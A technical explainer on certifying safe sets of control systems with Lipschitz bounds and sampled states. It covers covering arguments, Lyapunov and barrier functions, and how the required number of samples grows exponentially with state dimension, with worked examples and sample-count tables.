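# Sampling density and the curse of dimensionality in Lipschitz-based safe-set certification

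## What does a Lipschitz certificate prove from finitely many sampled states?

A Lipschitz certificate proves that a function is positive throughout a region, using only its values at finitely many points and a bound on how fast it can change. Control engineers use such certificates to show that a machine, often one that a neural network steers, will not crash or fall over from any starting condition in the region. The method is a form of black-box certification because it needs neither a formula for the function nor access to a network's weights. The number of points required grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine.

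The *state* of a system is a list of real numbers that specifies its condition at one moment, and the *state dimension* n is the length of that list. An inverted pendulum, a pole that must balance upright on its pivot, has n = 2, for its angle and angular velocity. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model car on a race track with n = 5: two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. A *policy* is a rule that picks a control input, such as a torque or an acceleration, for each state. The *constraints* define which states the designer permits. The car must stay on the track, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and keep its rate of turn within a limit.

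The *safe set* contains only the states from which some policy can keep the system within its constraints. A state can satisfy the constraints now and still be outside this set. For example, a car at full speed a few centimetres from the barrier is on the track, but no steering or braking will keep it there. When Wang and colleagues computed the safe set for the model car, the safe part of the track shrank inwards as the speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

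A *safety value* V is a function of the state whose positive sign is meant to indicate safety. The standard construction starts from a signed distance l, positive at permitted states and negative at forbidden ones. From a state x, follow the trajectory that stays as far from trouble as any control can manage, and record the smallest l along the way:

V(x) = sup over controls of the minimum over time of l(x(t)).

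V(x) is positive if some control can keep the system out of the forbidden states forever from state x, and negative if every control fails. Most nonlinear systems have no known formula for V, so researchers approximate it on a grid or with a neural network. Either way, they have values at particular states and still need to determine whether the states in between are safe.

### The covering argument

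Answering that question takes a notion of distance. A *norm*, written ‖x − y‖, measures how far apart two states are. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the 1-norm adds up the absolute differences of the coordinates, and the max norm takes the largest of them. A function V has *Lipschitz constant* L on a region if

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y in the region.

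V can change by at most L per unit of distance, so L is meaningful only for a specified norm. For V(x) = x₁ + x₂, the smallest valid L is √2 in the Euclidean norm, 1 in the 1-norm and 2 in the max norm. Units also matter, because the norm sets how many radians of angle count as much as one metre per second of speed.

Suppose we sample finitely many states x₁, …, x_N. They form a *cover* of the region, or an *ε-net*, if every state in the region lies within distance ε of at least one of them. The smallest ε for which this holds is the *covering radius*. On a regular grid, the covering radius differs from the spacing between neighbouring points by a factor that depends on the norm and the dimension.

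**Proposition.** Suppose V has Lipschitz constant L on a region, and the samples form an ε-net of that region in the same norm. If V(xᵢ) > Lε at every sample xᵢ, then V(x) > 0 at every state x in the region.

**Proof.** Given x, some sample xᵢ satisfies ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε, so V(x) ≥ V(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ V(xᵢ) − Lε > 0.

This guarantee is deterministic and holds for every state in the region. The samples can come from a grid, a random generator or a human driver, as long as they cover the region. If the samples satisfy only V(xᵢ) ≥ Lε, the same two-line argument gives V(x) ≥ 0.

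The same inequality has a local form that needs no common ε. A single sample with value v > 0 certifies the open ball of radius v/L around it, because V falls by at most L per unit of distance and so cannot reach zero inside that ball. A region is certified if these balls cover it. The balls are large deep inside the safe set, where V is large, so samples can be sparser there than near the edge, where the balls are small.

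Nobody can squeeze more out of the same data. Consider the function

g(x) = max over i of [V(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖].

The function g has Lipschitz constant L and agrees with V at every sample, so someone who knows only the sampled values and L cannot rule out that V is g. Since g is zero or negative at every state outside the balls, the sampled values and L guarantee that V is positive on the union of the balls and nowhere else. Certifying a larger set requires more samples, a smaller valid L, or other knowledge of V.

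### A worked example

Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 2, L = 2, and the samples are at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. Every point of the interval lies within ε = 0.25 of a sample, so each sampled value has to exceed Lε = 0.5.

| Sample | Value of V | Exceeds 0.5? | Part of the region that this sample certifies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | yes | 0 to 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | yes | 0.15 to 1.35 |
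| 1.25 | 0.7 | yes | 0.90 to 1.60 |
| 1.75 | 0.2 | no | 1.65 to 1.85 |

The first three samples prove that V is positive from 0 to 1.5, since each point there is within 0.25 of one of them. The one-sample rule extends this range to 1.6 and also proves that V is positive between 1.65 and 1.85. The proof does not cover the intervals from 1.6 to 1.65 and from 1.85 to 2.

The fourth sample failed the test, but its value is positive, so the state 1.75 is safe. Nearby states may not be, because at least two different functions fit all four samples and satisfy the Lipschitz bound. One runs in straight lines between the samples, stays level beyond the outer two, and is positive everywhere. Another matches it up to 1.75 and then falls at the maximum rate of 2, reaching −0.1 at 1.9. The failure therefore shows that the samples don't provide enough evidence to decide whether the nearby states are safe,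 and it is not evidence that any state is unsafe.

More samples can settle the question. New samples at 1.625 and 1.875 would each have to cover a radius of only 0.125, so the threshold would drop to 0.25. Values of 0.35 and 0.3 would then certify the rest of the interval. A value of −0.02 at 1.875 would instead rule out certification, because V would be negative there and, by the same inequality with the signs reversed, everywhere within 0.01 of it.

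A cover of radius ε certifies every state x with V(x) > 2Lε, because the nearest sample then has a value above Lε and passes. Here that means every state with a value above 1. States with values between 0 and 2Lε may or may not be certified, depending on where the samples fall, and the band around V = 0 always contains some states that no cover of that radius can decide.

The proof requires L to be a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the real constant were 4, the threshold would be 1.0, only the sample at 0.75 would pass, and the proof for the interval from 0 to 1.5 would be invalid. An L that is too large only requires more samples than necessary, but one that is too small can certify a state where V is negative.

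### What is the sampled function?

The proposition holds for any Lipschitz function V. Whether a positive value of V at a state also means that the machine is safe there depends on the sampled quantity, and the literature uses three quite different ones.

In the simplest case, the sampled value is the output of a neural network trained to approximate V. A cover then proves that the network is positive on the region, which does not by itself make any state there safe. For example, a network that outputs 1 at every input has Lipschitz constant 0, so one sample certifies it as positive on the entire state space, for any system. Real networks approximate V better than this, but they can still be positive at unsafe states. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, point out that training often stops at a suboptimal solution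 even when the training error is close to zero, so the set where the learned value is positive may not match the true one. They simulated two tasks in which a vehicle has to overtake another without a collision. The learned policy succeeded from about 89% of the starting states that the learned value marked as good in a drone race, and from 99% on a highway. A failed run does not prove that success was impossible from its starting state, since a better policy might have succeeded, but it does show that a positive learned value did not guarantee success under the learned policy.

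A second choice is to sample a lower bound on the true value. The engineer simulates the policy forward from the sampled state (a *rollout*), bounds how far a neighbouring start and any disturbances could push the trajectory off course, and checks that the worst case still respects the constraints. If it does, and the model of the machine is right, then the machine will respect the constraints over the simulated period from any of those neighbouring starts, even if the learned value is inaccurate. The calculation uses the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the constraints, both of which the engineer often knows, rather than those of the network.

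The true V is hard to compute and may have no Lipschitz constant, in which case the proposition cannot be applied to it directly. Wang and colleagues show that V is Lipschitz over a finite time horizon if l is bounded and Lipschitz, but that over an infinite horizon it need not even be continuous. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the system must reach a target as well as respect its constraints. The state follows x → 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with a control u of size at most 1 and a disturbance d of size at most 0.5, and the target lies below −1. At x = 0.5, full control against the worst disturbance just holds the state in place. From slightly below 0.5 the system eventually reaches the target, but from 0.5 upwards it never does, so the value jumps at 0.5. No finite L holds across a jump, so no cover can certify states across one. Discounting, which gives later events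 less weight, can restore the Lipschitz property. The discounted value defined by Li and colleagues is Lipschitz whenever the discount factor times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1.

The remaining option is to sample the *slack* in a safety condition, meaning the amount by which a state satisfies it, which doesn't require the true value. Two classical theorems let us conclude that a system is safe for all time from a condition that is checked at individual states. The function in the condition can be a neural network and need not resemble the true V, because the theorem makes its sign meaningful once the condition holds at every state of the region. The covering argument extends the condition from finitely many sampled states to all of them. Most past uses of the covering argument in learned control have sampled slack in this way.

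### From Lyapunov functions to barrier functions

The older of the two theorems is Lyapunov's. A *Lyapunov function* W is zero at a resting state, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every time step under a given policy, much like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Write f(x) for the state that follows x under the policy, and let s(x) = W(x) − W(f(x)) be the decrease in W. A level set consists of all states where W is at most some number c. If s is positive everywhere in a level set except at the resting state, then trajectories that begin in the set never leave it and converge to rest. This notion of safety is narrower than the one above because it concerns a single policy and also requires convergence.

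Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, checked the fall on a grid. Their theorem requires s(xᵢ) > Lε at each grid point in the level set, with distances in the 1-norm, and concludes that W falls between the grid points as well. They also spelled out a valid constant for s. If W, the dynamics and the policy have Lipschitz constants L_W, L_f and L_π, then moving the state by one unit moves the control by at most L_π, hence the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π), and hence W at the next state by at most L_W L_f(1 + L_π). Adding L_W for the change in W at the present state gives

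L = L_W L_f(1 + L_π) + L_W.

In this setting the dynamics are partly unknown, and a statistical model learned from measurements supplies predictions with error bars. The check uses the pessimistic end of those bars, so the conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the error bars are wrong somewhere. The uncertainty comes only from the model of the dynamics, since the step from grid points to the continuum is still deterministic.

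At the resting state W does not fall, so s is zero there, and within distance ε of it s can be at most Lε. No sample that close can pass the test. The cover therefore always leaves a small region uncovered around the state the policy is supposed to reach, and that region needs a separate argument. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that an initial policy already stabilises the system in some small set around rest, which is the kind of knowledge needed.

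That work took W as given. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) instead learns W, so that its level sets can take the shape of the true region from which the policy recovers. Richards and colleagues cite the 2017 theorem for the check and write it as Δv(x) < −Lτ, where Δv is the change in the Lyapunov function (the negative of s) and τ measures how densely the points cover the region. Their network computes W(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), and restrictions on the layers of φ ensure, before any training, that W is zero only at rest and positive elsewhere. Training does not guarantee that W falls everywhere, because it only penalises violations at sampled states. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) stresses that even a penalty of exactly zero over all the training points is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid. Richards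 and colleagues therefore ran the covering check on a discretised state space as training went on, and claimed as safe only the largest level set that passed. On a simulated inverted pendulum, with n = 2, the learned function matched the true region better than a quadratic or a polynomial one did. This supports the value of a flexible W, but an experiment with two state dimensions hardly tests how many points the cover needs as the dimension grows.

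The second theorem concerns *barrier functions*, which ask for safety without convergence. Let B be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the set one hopes to certify and negative outside it. Suppose that at every state some permitted control u makes the slack

q(x) = (rate of change of B at x under u) + α(B(x))

zero or more, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may then decrease, but ever more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it cannot decrease further. A controller that always respects the condition never lets the system out.

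In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learned such a B from recordings of an expert driving the system safely. Each record holds a state xᵢ and the control uᵢ that the expert chose there. They define the region to certify as the union of balls of radius ε around the recorded states, so these states form an ε-net by construction. Their Proposition 3.3 shows that q(x) ≥ 0 throughout the region if q(xᵢ) ≥ m at every recorded state under the expert's control, for some margin m > 0, and ε ≤ m/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of q around xᵢ. The proof is the two-line argument above in its non-strict form. The theorem requires only that *some* control work at each state, and uᵢ works for every state in its ball.

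Slack alone does not prove that the certified set lies inside the constraints, as the constant function again shows. If B equals 1 everywhere, its rate of change is zero and q = α(1) is positive at every state. The condition then holds, but only because the certified set is the set of all states, which no system can leave. Robey and colleagues use the same tool to prove that the certified set lies inside the constraints. They place further samples in a thin layer around the region and require B ≤ −m there, where m is a second margin. By their Proposition 3.1, B is then negative on the entire layer, which confines the certified set to the region. A corollary shows that B is at least zero on an inner part of the region, so the certified set is not trivially small.

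These demands conflict, because B has to drop from a positive margin to a negative one over a short distance while its Lipschitz constant stays low. The remedy is a buffer near the edge of the region, where B need not reach the positive margin. In a two-dimensional test problem, the recorded states covered the region with ε ≈ 0.0167 and the outer samples covered the layer with radius 0.033. The margins were 0.1 for the positive values of B, 0.3 for the negative ones and 0.01 for the slack. Dividing each margin by the corresponding radius gives the steepest slopes the proofs allow, about 6 and 9 for B and only 0.6 for q. The learned certified set was a ring with radii of roughly 0.23 and 0.40. To check the conditions, the team used the size of the gradient at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant. This is not strictly a proof, because the function could be steeper elsewhere in the ball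 than at its centre, though over a radius of 0.0167 the difference is probably small.

A year later, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extended the conditions to systems with imperfectly known dynamics and to controllers that receive only camera images. It describes the 2020 result as the first set of conditions that guarantees a learned barrier function by Lipschitz and covering arguments. That claim is fair if read narrowly. The inequality had been applied to Lyapunov functions since at least 2017, and Robey and colleagues mention an earlier project that learned a barrier function together with a policy and verified the function afterwards by Lipschitz arguments. Their 2020 work added requirements on the data, the margins and the constants that can be stated before training.

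In more recent work, Li and colleagues apply the same inequality to rollouts instead, with one ball per simulated trajectory. They use it either offline, over a list of states whose balls cover a chosen region, or online, for the single ball around the vehicle's current state.

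## How many samples does a uniform cover need as the state dimension grows?

A uniform cover gives every sample the same radius ε. If every sampled value exceeds a margin m, the largest radius the proof allows is ε = m/L, so every state in the region must lie within m/L of a sample. For a cube of side a, this takes about (aL/2m)^n samples with distances in the max norm and about (aL√n/2m)^n for an ordinary grid with Euclidean distances. In both cases, the exponent n is the state dimension.

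### Counting the points of a grid

Cut each side of the cube into k equal pieces of length h = a/k, and put a sample at the centre of each of the k^n small cubes that result. The grid spacing is then h. The states farthest from any sample are the corners of the small cubes, which differ from the nearest centre by h/2 in every coordinate. In the max norm (also called the sup norm) that distance is h/2, whatever the dimension. The proof therefore needs h ≤ 2m/L, and the grid has

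N = ⌈aL/2m⌉^n points,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a = 1, L = 1 and m just above 0.1, this makes five points per axis, so 25 points in the plane and 15,625 in six dimensions.

In the Euclidean norm the same corner lies at distance √(n(h/2)²) = h√n/2 from the centre. The spacing has to shrink as the dimension grows, and the count becomes

N = ⌈aL√n/2m⌉^n.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, calculate the number of samples for a box with unequal sides. They use a spacing of 2ε/√n, round up the number of points on each axis separately, and multiply these numbers together.

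If L is a Euclidean constant, comparing each sampled value with Lh instead of L times the covering radius is guaranteed to be safe only when h√n/2 ≤ h, which means n ≤ 4. In nine dimensions, the cell corners lie 1.5h from the nearest sample. A function that equals 1.2Lh at every grid point and falls at rate L with distance from the nearest one passes the test at every sample, but equals −0.3Lh at the corners. In the max norm, the rule is safe in every dimension but requires twice the necessary margin. Halving the spacing to meet that requirement multiplies the number of points by 2^n.

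### What a change of norm costs

The max-norm formula is smaller by a factor of √n on every axis, but L stands for a different number in each formula, so this difference doesn't by itself show that the max norm needs fewer samples.

In the 1-norm, a corner of a cube with side h lies nh/2 from the centre, because each of the n coordinates contributes h/2. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses this norm to verify neural-network policies for systems with random noise. For a covering radius τ, its boxes extend only τ/n from the centre along each axis, so that every state in a box is within τ of the centre in the 1-norm. These boxes are n times narrower than max-norm boxes with the same radius, so filling the region takes n^n times as many, or 46,656 times as many in six dimensions. The 1-norm is convenient,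 though, because the distance between two state-control pairs is the distance between the states plus the distance between the controls. The constant of Berkenkamp and colleagues relies on this.

Most of that factor can come back through the constant. Any two states are at least as far apart in the 1-norm as in the Euclidean norm, and at least as far apart in the Euclidean norm as in the max norm. The tightest constants therefore satisfy L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ L_∞. For a smooth V, L₁ is the largest single partial derivative, L₂ is the greatest length of the gradient, and L_∞ is the greatest sum of the absolute partial derivatives. A cubic grid needs about

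- aL_∞/2m points per axis in the max norm,
- a√n·L₂/2m in the Euclidean norm,
- an·L₁/2m in the 1-norm.

Since L_∞ ≤ √n·L₂ ≤ n·L₁, the max norm with its own tightest constant never needs more points than the other two. How much it saves depends on V. For V = x₁ + x₂ in the plane, with the constants given earlier, all three formulas give the same grid, with a/m points per axis. For V = x₁ in n dimensions, all three constants are 1, and the max norm saves a factor of √n per axis over the Euclidean norm and n over the 1-norm. The saving comes from knowing that V depends on few coordinates. An engineer who knows only a Euclidean constant has to multiply it by √n to get a valid max-norm constant, which gives the same count as the Euclidean formula.

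### The volume bound

A cubic grid is an inefficient cover in the Euclidean norm. The ball that each sample certifies must reach the corners of its small cube, so it extends far past the faces into regions that other samples cover. Other arrangements of points have less overlap, but the balls' total volume must still be at least that of the region, which limits how few samples they can use.

The *covering number* is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover the region. A Euclidean ball of radius ε in n dimensions has volume v_n·ε^n, where v_n = π^(n/2)/Γ(1 + n/2) is the volume of the unit ball. For even n, Γ(1 + n/2) is just the factorial of n/2. If N balls cover a cube of volume a^n, their volumes must add up to at least a^n, so

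N ≥ (a/ε)^n / v_n = (aL/m)^n / v_n.

Reznikov and Saff (2015) use the same argument in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* to show that, for far more general n-dimensional regions, the covering radius of any N points is at least a constant times N^(−1/n).

To compare the grid with this bound, divide one by the other. Apart from rounding, the ratio is v_n(√n/2)^n. Stirling's approximation for the factorial gives v_n ≈ (2πe/n)^(n/2)/√(πn), and the ratio becomes

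(πe/2)^(n/2)/√(πn) ≈ 2.07^n/√(πn).

A cubic grid uses more points than an ideal arrangement without overlap, and the ratio grows exponentially with the state dimension n, though with a modest base. The ideal arrangement would be equivalent to using about 2.07 times fewer points along each axis. This saving is large in twelve dimensions, but the number of samples would still grow exponentially with n.

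In the max norm, the balls are cubes that fit together without overlap, and no cover uses fewer of them than the grid does. To prove this, let k = ⌈a/2ε⌉ and suppose k is at least 2. Spacing k points evenly along each axis, from one end to the other, gives k^n points. The spacing a/(k − 1) is greater than 2ε, so no ball of radius ε can contain two of these points. Any cover therefore needs at least k^n balls, which is the number the grid uses.

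The table below gives the sample counts for a cube of side 1, with L = 1 in the stated norm and a margin just above 0.1.

| State dimension n | Max-norm grid | Euclidean cubic grid | Volume bound for any Euclidean cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 625 | 10,000 | about 2,030 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 4.8 million | about 194,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3.9 × 10^9 |
| 12 | 244 million | 1.2 × 10^15 | 7.5 × 10^11 |

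The two grid columns apply to different classes of functions. In the first, V changes by at most 1 when every coordinate moves by 1 at once, which is a much stronger assumption in twelve dimensions than in two. In the second, the gradient of V has length at most 1, and the points per axis rise from 8 at n = 2 to 18 at n = 12. With L₂ fixed, the Euclidean count therefore grows faster than exponentially in n.

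At n = 12 the cubic grid uses about 1,500 times as many samples as the volume bound, partly because 17.3 points per axis must be rounded up to 18. Even a perfect arrangement would need at least 750 billion samples. Any black-box method also needs at least as many samples as the covering number to certify a function that equals m everywhere, because each sample certifies only a ball of radius m/L.

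Halving the margin m doubles the number of points per axis, which multiplies the total count by about 2^n. With a margin just above 0.05, the max-norm grid goes from 25 points to 100 at n = 2, from 15,625 to a million at n = 6, and from 244 million to a trillion at n = 12. Doubling L or the side of the cube has the same effect.

### Covers made of random samples

Robey and colleagues recommend either gridding or random sampling to build an ε-net, and say that both take on the order of (r/ε)^n samples for a region of diameter r. They call the exponential dependence on n undesirable, and hope that expert demonstrations will keep r small by confining the region to states that matter. Halving r divides the count by 2^n. However, random sampling needs more samples than a grid because it leaves gaps by chance. It is easier to use on regions with curved or irregular edges, since it needs only a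 way to draw states from the region.

A standard argument shows how many are enough. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) uses a version of it to approximate the possible outcomes of a robot's collisions. Divide the cube into K equal cells, each small enough that any two states in it are within ε of each other. If every cell holds at least one sample, the samples form an ε-net. A particular cell stays empty after N independent uniform draws with probability (1 − 1/K)^N. The probability that some cell stays empty is at most the sum over all K cells:

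K(1 − 1/K)^N ≤ K·e^(−N/K).

The probability that N samples leave any of the K cells empty is at most δ once N ≥ K·ln(K/δ). The engineer can also check the cells after the draw. If every cell holds a sample, the cover is certain, and δ only bounds the probability of having to draw more samples.

N is larger than the grid count because of the logarithm and because the cells must be smaller. A random point can land anywhere in its cell, so the cell has to be half as wide as the small cube around a grid point, which makes K about 2^n times the grid count. In the table's max-norm example, K = 10^n. With δ = 1%, the argument requires 921 samples instead of 25 at n = 2, and 18 million instead of 15,625 at n = 6.

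Little of that excess comes from looseness in the proof. With ε = 0.1, a sample is within ε of a given corner of the unit cube only if it falls in a box of side 0.1 at that corner. In six dimensions, that box has a millionth of the cube's volume, so hitting it with 99% probability takes 4.6 million draws, nearly 300 times the size of the whole grid. A cover must have a sample in the corresponding box at each of the cube's 64 corners.

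More generally, a large share of the samples in a complete cover is needed to reach the corners. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (2022) reports a covering radius of about 2.12 for one arrangement of points in the cube [−1, 1]^10. In high dimensions, balls with about 0.577 times the full covering radius are enough to cover 99.99% of the volume. If the count scales as ε^(−n), that difference in radius corresponds to a factor of about 240 in samples at n = 10, and a certificate that must hold at every state needs the larger number.

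Away from edges and corners, random points do much better. Reznikov and Saff prove that N random points on a smooth closed surface of dimension n have a covering radius that misses the best possible order by a factor of only (log N)^(1/n). For small ε, the number of samples approaches the volume bound times ln N. At n = 12 that logarithm is around 30, against the 1,500 or so that the cubic grid wastes, so randomness alone is not a bad way to cover the interior of a region in the Euclidean norm. (The limit ignores terms that grow more slowly, and these are not negligible at realistic sample sizes.)

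A smooth boundary only slightly raises the number of samples needed in low dimensions. Penrose (2021), in *Random Euclidean coverage from within*, shows that N·πε³/ln N tends to 1 for a three-dimensional region of volume 1 with a smooth boundary. Without a boundary, the limit is 3/4. The boundary raises the number of samples by about a third because a ball centred on it has only half its volume inside the region.

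Covering-radius formulas can mislead anyone who uses them to plan a sample budget, because solving for the number of samples raises any constant factor in the radius to the power of the dimension. *UVIP* (2021), which bounds how far a reinforcement-learning policy falls short of the best one, proves that, with probability 1 − δ, N random points in the n-dimensional unit cube have a covering radius of at most a constant times √n·(ln(1/δ)·ln N/N)^(1/n). In the paper's explicit bound on the average radius, the constant is about 11, which multiplies the sample count by almost two million in six dimensions. The cell argument gives much smaller sample counts for the same guarantee.

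A small example shows the effect of the logarithm. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, asks what 40 random test runs can prove about a learned simulator of a cart. The test uses one step from each run to keep the samples independent, which gives 40 points in a three-dimensional space of position, velocity and action. With eight cells, the probability that at least one is empty is at most 8·(7/8)^40 = 3.8%. With nine, the bound rises to 8.1%, above the permitted 5%. The best eight-cell partition splits position in two and action in four but leaves velocity undivided, so 40 points, an average of five per cell, give no resolution along one of the three axes. The bound is almost exact, since the true probability for eight cells is 3.80%, and every cell received a point in 384 of 400 simulated repetitions.

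Random samples can also support a guarantee without forming a cover, which removes the ln N. Mulagaleti and Del Prete fix the function before drawing the samples. If all N samples pass the check with the required margin, then with confidence 1 − θ, the states that would fail occupy at most a fraction 7·ln(2/θ)/(3(N − 1)) of the region. If their volume is less than that of a ball of radius ε, they cannot fill such a ball, so each failing state has a passing state within ε. The Lipschitz argument can start from that passing state even if it was not sampled. For 95% confidence, the required N is about 8.6 times the volume bound, so it still grows exponentially with n, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete point out.

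Their formula uses the volume of a full ball, which is too optimistic at the edge of the region. For example, suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and the states below 0.15 fail. The set of failing states contains no ball with a radius above 0.075, even though the state 0 is 0.15 away from the nearest passing state. At a corner of an n-dimensional box, only a fraction 1/2^n of the ball lies inside the box, so a guarantee that includes the corners can need up to 2^n times as many samples. Aguilar Martín explicitly includes this 1/2^n correction in a similar bound.

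Mulagaleti and Del Prete tested the method on a system with n = 2. Certifying the whole set with a single radius took between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on how strict a barrier condition they were proving. At the strictest setting, their margin and Lipschitz constants imply a radius of about 0.0034, in a ring-shaped region roughly five units across. With the same radius, adding a third dimension of similar width would multiply the number of samples by about a thousand.

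### Which coordinates count towards n?

The exponent is the number of independent coordinates the samples must cover, which can differ from the state dimension.

Controls add to the dimension if the claim has to hold for every control. Checking a learned simulator, for instance, requires comparing it with the real system at many combinations of state and action, so Aguilar Martín's bounds have the exponent n + p for p control inputs. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) likewise assumes a Lipschitz constant over states and controls jointly when it designs a controller from data. With five points per axis, adding two controls to a six-dimensional state increases the grid from 15,625 points to 390,625.

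If a policy picks the control, the control is a function of the state, so it affects the number of samples through L_π and its dimension no longer adds to the exponent. The barrier condition of Robey and colleagues also keeps the control dimension out of the exponent, because it requires only one suitable control per state.

Some state vectors contain redundant components. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) describes each joint of a robot arm by its angle, its velocity, the error relative to a planned motion, the rate of change of that error, and a fixed combination of the last two. A two-joint arm therefore has state dimension n = 10. The paper bounds how badly a learned Lyapunov function can violate its condition between random samples, with an error term proportional to N^(−1/(n+2)) for N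 samples, or N^(−1/12) here. With 100,000 samples this factor is still 0.38, and halving it takes 4,096 times as many samples.

The two authors consider 10,000 to 100,000 samples enough for a meaningful bound if the network's Lipschitz constant is kept small. This is hard to accept without measured constants, because the factor multiplies a term that includes the Lipschitz constant and the diameter of the region, and their conservative estimate for the slope of the Lyapunov function alone is about 600. The exponent can be reduced from 10 to 8 by covering only the eight-dimensional surface on which the states lie, since the fifth number for each joint follows from the third and fourth.

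Disturbances are the hardest case, because neither the engineer nor the policy chooses them. One option is to divide their range into cells as well. Badings and colleagues do this for random noise. At each sampled state, they bound the certificate's next value over each noise cell and weight each bound by the cell's probability. The total work grows with the number of state cells times the number of noise cells, so the noise dimensions add to its exponent, although the noise grid can be coarser than the state grid.

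The other option is to spend margin instead of samples. Li and colleagues simulate a single trajectory without disturbances from each sampled state. Let L_x and L_d be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with respect to the state and the disturbance, and let D be the largest possible disturbance. After t steps, any disturbed trajectory that starts within ε of the sample and receives the same controls is within

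L_x^t·ε + (1 + L_x + … + L_x^(t−1))·L_d·D

of the simulated one. The sample count depends only on the state dimension, however many disturbances act on the system. The price is a margin that has to absorb the second term, which does not shrink with ε. In the one-dimensional example of Li and colleagues, L_x = 1.01, L_d = 0.01 and D = 0.5. Over 100 steps the initial distance grows by a factor of 2.7, and the disturbance adds 0.85 to it. If the simulated trajectory passes closer than that to a forbidden state, this bound cannot certify the starting state, no matter how densely the engineer samples.

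## Can a better choice of sample points avoid the exponential growth?

A better choice of sample points cannot avoid the exponential growth in black-box certification. A method that uses only sampled values and a Lipschitz constant needs a full cover in the worst case, even if it picks each sample after seeing all the earlier results. A better arrangement can use fewer samples than a cubic grid or random points, but the number still grows exponentially with the state dimension n.

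### The lowest function that fits the data

Suppose the samples x₁, …, x_N have values v₁, …, v_N, and no two values differ by more than L times the distance between their samples. Among all functions with Lipschitz constant L that fit these values, the lowest is the function g from the first section, g(x) = maxᵢ (vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖). Each term is a downward cone with its tip at a sample, and g is the upper surface of these cones.

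- At a sample xⱼ, the j-th cone has height vⱼ and no other cone is higher, because the values respect L. So g fits the data.
- Every cone has Lipschitz constant L, and taking a maximum preserves that constant.
- If f has constant L and fits the data, then f(x) ≥ vᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖ for every i, so f(x) ≥ g(x).

*Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) credits McShane's work of 1934 for the mirror image of g, the minimum over i of vᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖, which is the highest function that fits. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, use both functions to bound the value at an unsampled state, which can be anything between the lowest function and the highest. In the worked example with L = 2, where the last two samples were 0.7 at 1.25 and 0.2 at 1.75, the value at 1.9 can be anything from −0.1 to 0.5. The midpoint, 0.2, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case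 error, but a certificate depends only on the lower end of the range.

Covering is necessary as well as sufficient, because g is zero or negative wherever the balls of radius vᵢ/L leave a gap. A more advanced interpolation may predict V better between the samples, but it cannot enlarge the proven region without another assumption about V.

### Choosing the samples one at a time

This argument takes the samples as given, but an adaptive method might find better ones. To rule this out, we can consider an opponent who answers the queries without choosing a function in advance. The answers only have to be consistent with L, and the opponent returns the same margin m every time.

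If every answer is m, a deterministic method always makes the same sequence of queries, because each query depends only on the earlier answers. Suppose it stops after fewer queries than the covering number of the region at radius m/L. Then some state x* is farther than m/L from every query. The constant function m and the function g, which is negative at x*, both fit all the answers, so the method cannot distinguish them. If it certifies the region, the certificate is false for g, and if it does not, it fails to certify the constant function, which is positive everywhere with margin m.

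A deterministic black-box method that never issues a false certificate therefore needs at least as many samples as the covering number to certify the constant function. In the max norm, the ordinary grid uses exactly this many, so even the best adaptive method needs 244 million samples in the twelve-dimensional example with a margin just above 0.1. In the Euclidean norm, the volume bound of about 750 billion samples also applies to adaptive methods.

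*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives a lower bound on the number of queries for each individual function, not only for constant ones. The bound applies to algorithms that look for a function's maximum and must also prove how large their error can be. For a constant function, a single query finds the maximum, but certifying it to within m takes about (L/m)^n queries, because the function could have a bump between the samples. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm knows the function exactly, since the certificate must also be valid for every other function that would have produced the same answers.

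A similar construction works for safety values. Let L′ < L be the true Lipschitz constant of V, and let x* be a state with value v > 0. Subtract from V a cone of height v and slope L − L′ centred at x*. The new function still has Lipschitz constant L, equals zero at x*, and differs from V only within distance v/(L − L′) of x*, so no method can certify x* without a sample within that distance. Any sample closer than v/(L + L′) is enough to certify x*. If L′ is half of L, the required distance lies between 2v/(3L) and 2v/L, so the samples must be dense wherever V is small.

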